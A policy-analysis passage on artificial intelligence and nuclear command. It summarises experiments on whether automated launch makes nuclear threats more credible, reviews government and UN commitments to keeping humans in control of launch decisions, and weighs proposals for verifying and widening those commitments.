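Automation might also make a state's threats more credible. A leader who threatens nuclear war over a small country may be bluffing, since carrying out the threat could be suicidal. Schelling compared such confrontations to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel has an advantage because the other driver knows that the first can no longer swerve. Handing the launch decision to a computer might give a state a similar advantage.

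Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three experiments, two with members of the British public and one with Members of Parliament (MPs). Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. President Putin first vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In later versions, he explicitly threatened to respond with at least one nuclear weapon. Either Putin would decide whether to launch, or an AI system would launch automatically when it detected a NATO attack. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon and said whether they would support defying the threat.

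The table compares the automatic threat with the explicit threat that left the decision to Putin.

| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Nuclear use seemed more likely | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Participants were less willing to defy the threat | Yes | No clear difference | Yes, by about 9 percentage points |
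| A nuclear accident seemed more likely | Yes, by more than 13 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference |

In the first experiment, participants read that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. The other two experiments used milder wording, which may explain some of the differences. The MPs' answers are puzzling because automation made them less willing to defy Putin even though it did not make his threat more believable to them. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

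Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. After the vague warning, 35% of participants in the first experiment thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon, compared with 56% after an explicit threat. Explicit threats also increased support for military spending, so they could harm the state that made them.

The experiments probably exaggerate what automation could achieve. Participants read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was on, but a real government would struggle to prove this to an enemy. A secret system could not strengthen a threat. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automation, and they describe the incentive to adopt it as somewhat limited. Their results still suggest that a reckless leader might see some advantage in removing the human decision, so promises to retain human control over launches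 have a purpose.

### What governments have promised

On 16 November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and the United Kingdom have a broader policy that covers "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". In October 2026 India's delegate told a United Nations committee that humans should make the decision, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges @UN Disarmament Debate* (2026). At least five of the nine nuclear-armed states have therefore endorsed the principle of human control.

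The United States has also put it into law. In the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year, Congress stated a policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decisions, but it set no penalty. A stricter bill, which Senator Edward Markey and others introduced in 2023, would have banned spending on systems that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

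The UN General Assembly has asked for more than these governments have offered. Its non-binding resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence...*, adopted on 1 December 2025, demands human control and oversight over nuclear command systems as a whole. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies explaining how they will ensure this.

The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour of the resolution and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. (The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* gives 115 to 8 for a committee vote on 6 November, also with 44 abstentions.) The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea voted against. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained, which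 means China abstained. Three of the governments that voted no had already promised human control over launch decisions. Their votes suggest they would not accept outside demands about the rest of their command systems.

Diplomacy in 2026 produced little that was stronger. The five-yearly review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). In December the 75 parties to a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, but all nine of those states boycotted the meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (2026).

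Kimball had hoped that Presidents Trump and Xi would start talks on nuclear risks and AI at their September summit. Axios reported that the two countries agreed to a dialogue on "super intelligence", and Washington announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents. The two governments might be able to use either to discuss nuclear command.

The table shows how far the main commitments go beyond formal authority.

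| Commitment | Human decision to launch | Information behind the decision | Minimum time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| China and the United States, 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| France and the United Kingdom | Yes | Yes, in general terms | No |
| UN General Assembly, 2025 | Yes | Yes, through oversight of the whole system | No, though it warns about shorter response times |
| India, 2026 | Yes | No | No |

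### Checking and widening the promises

None of these commitments includes a way for other countries to check it. Satellite photographs of missile silos cannot show whether a computer in a bunker needs a person's approval. A government would be reluctant to let foreign inspectors study its command software, because they might learn how to disable it. Even if it let them, engineers could change the software after the inspectors left. Kimball adds that governments have not agreed on definitions, so two states could promise human control and mean different things. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* also describes rivalry between states and uneven commitments as limits on the UN resolution.

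Even a promise that cannot be verified gives military planners a reason to reject an automated design, and domestic critics a standard to hold their government to. Leaders also have their own reasons to keep the decision to launch, since a faulty machine might launch against their wishes. These incentives are probably strong enough to make fully automatic launch unlikely in most nuclear-armed states, but they do much less to protect the quality of the information leaders receive. A leader may welcome software that produces faster and clearer briefings without knowing what it leaves out.

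Several proposals would address the information behind a launch decision as well as the decision itself. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations and to accept independent audits. The Federation of American Scientists lists special tests for nuclear-related AI, which would measure how people and software perform together and how the software fails when an enemy tries to deceive it. It also suggests starting with safer uses, such as maintenance, and preventing those systems from gradually taking on more sensitive tasks. Governments could do most of this without waiting for their rivals. The West Point experiment suggests that tests of nuclear-related AI should include cases in which officers cannot see the correct answer.

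Kimball also proposes talks on automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading towards nuclear use. These would resemble the circuit breakers that pause stock trading, but each state would have to trust its rivals to install them.

Leaders' time to decide may be easier to protect in ways that other countries can check. Kimball urges states to abandon plans for prompt nuclear retaliation, which would give leaders less reason to act on a warning alone. A government could secretly reverse an announced change of plan, but if it stored warheads away from their missiles, inspectors could check that without seeing any software. American and Russian inspectors counted warheads on each other's missiles for years under their arms treaties. Critics reply that, in a crisis, each side might rush to put its warheads back for fear that the other would finish first. Even so, a president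 would have hours or days, instead of minutes, to investigate a false alarm before those missiles could be launched.
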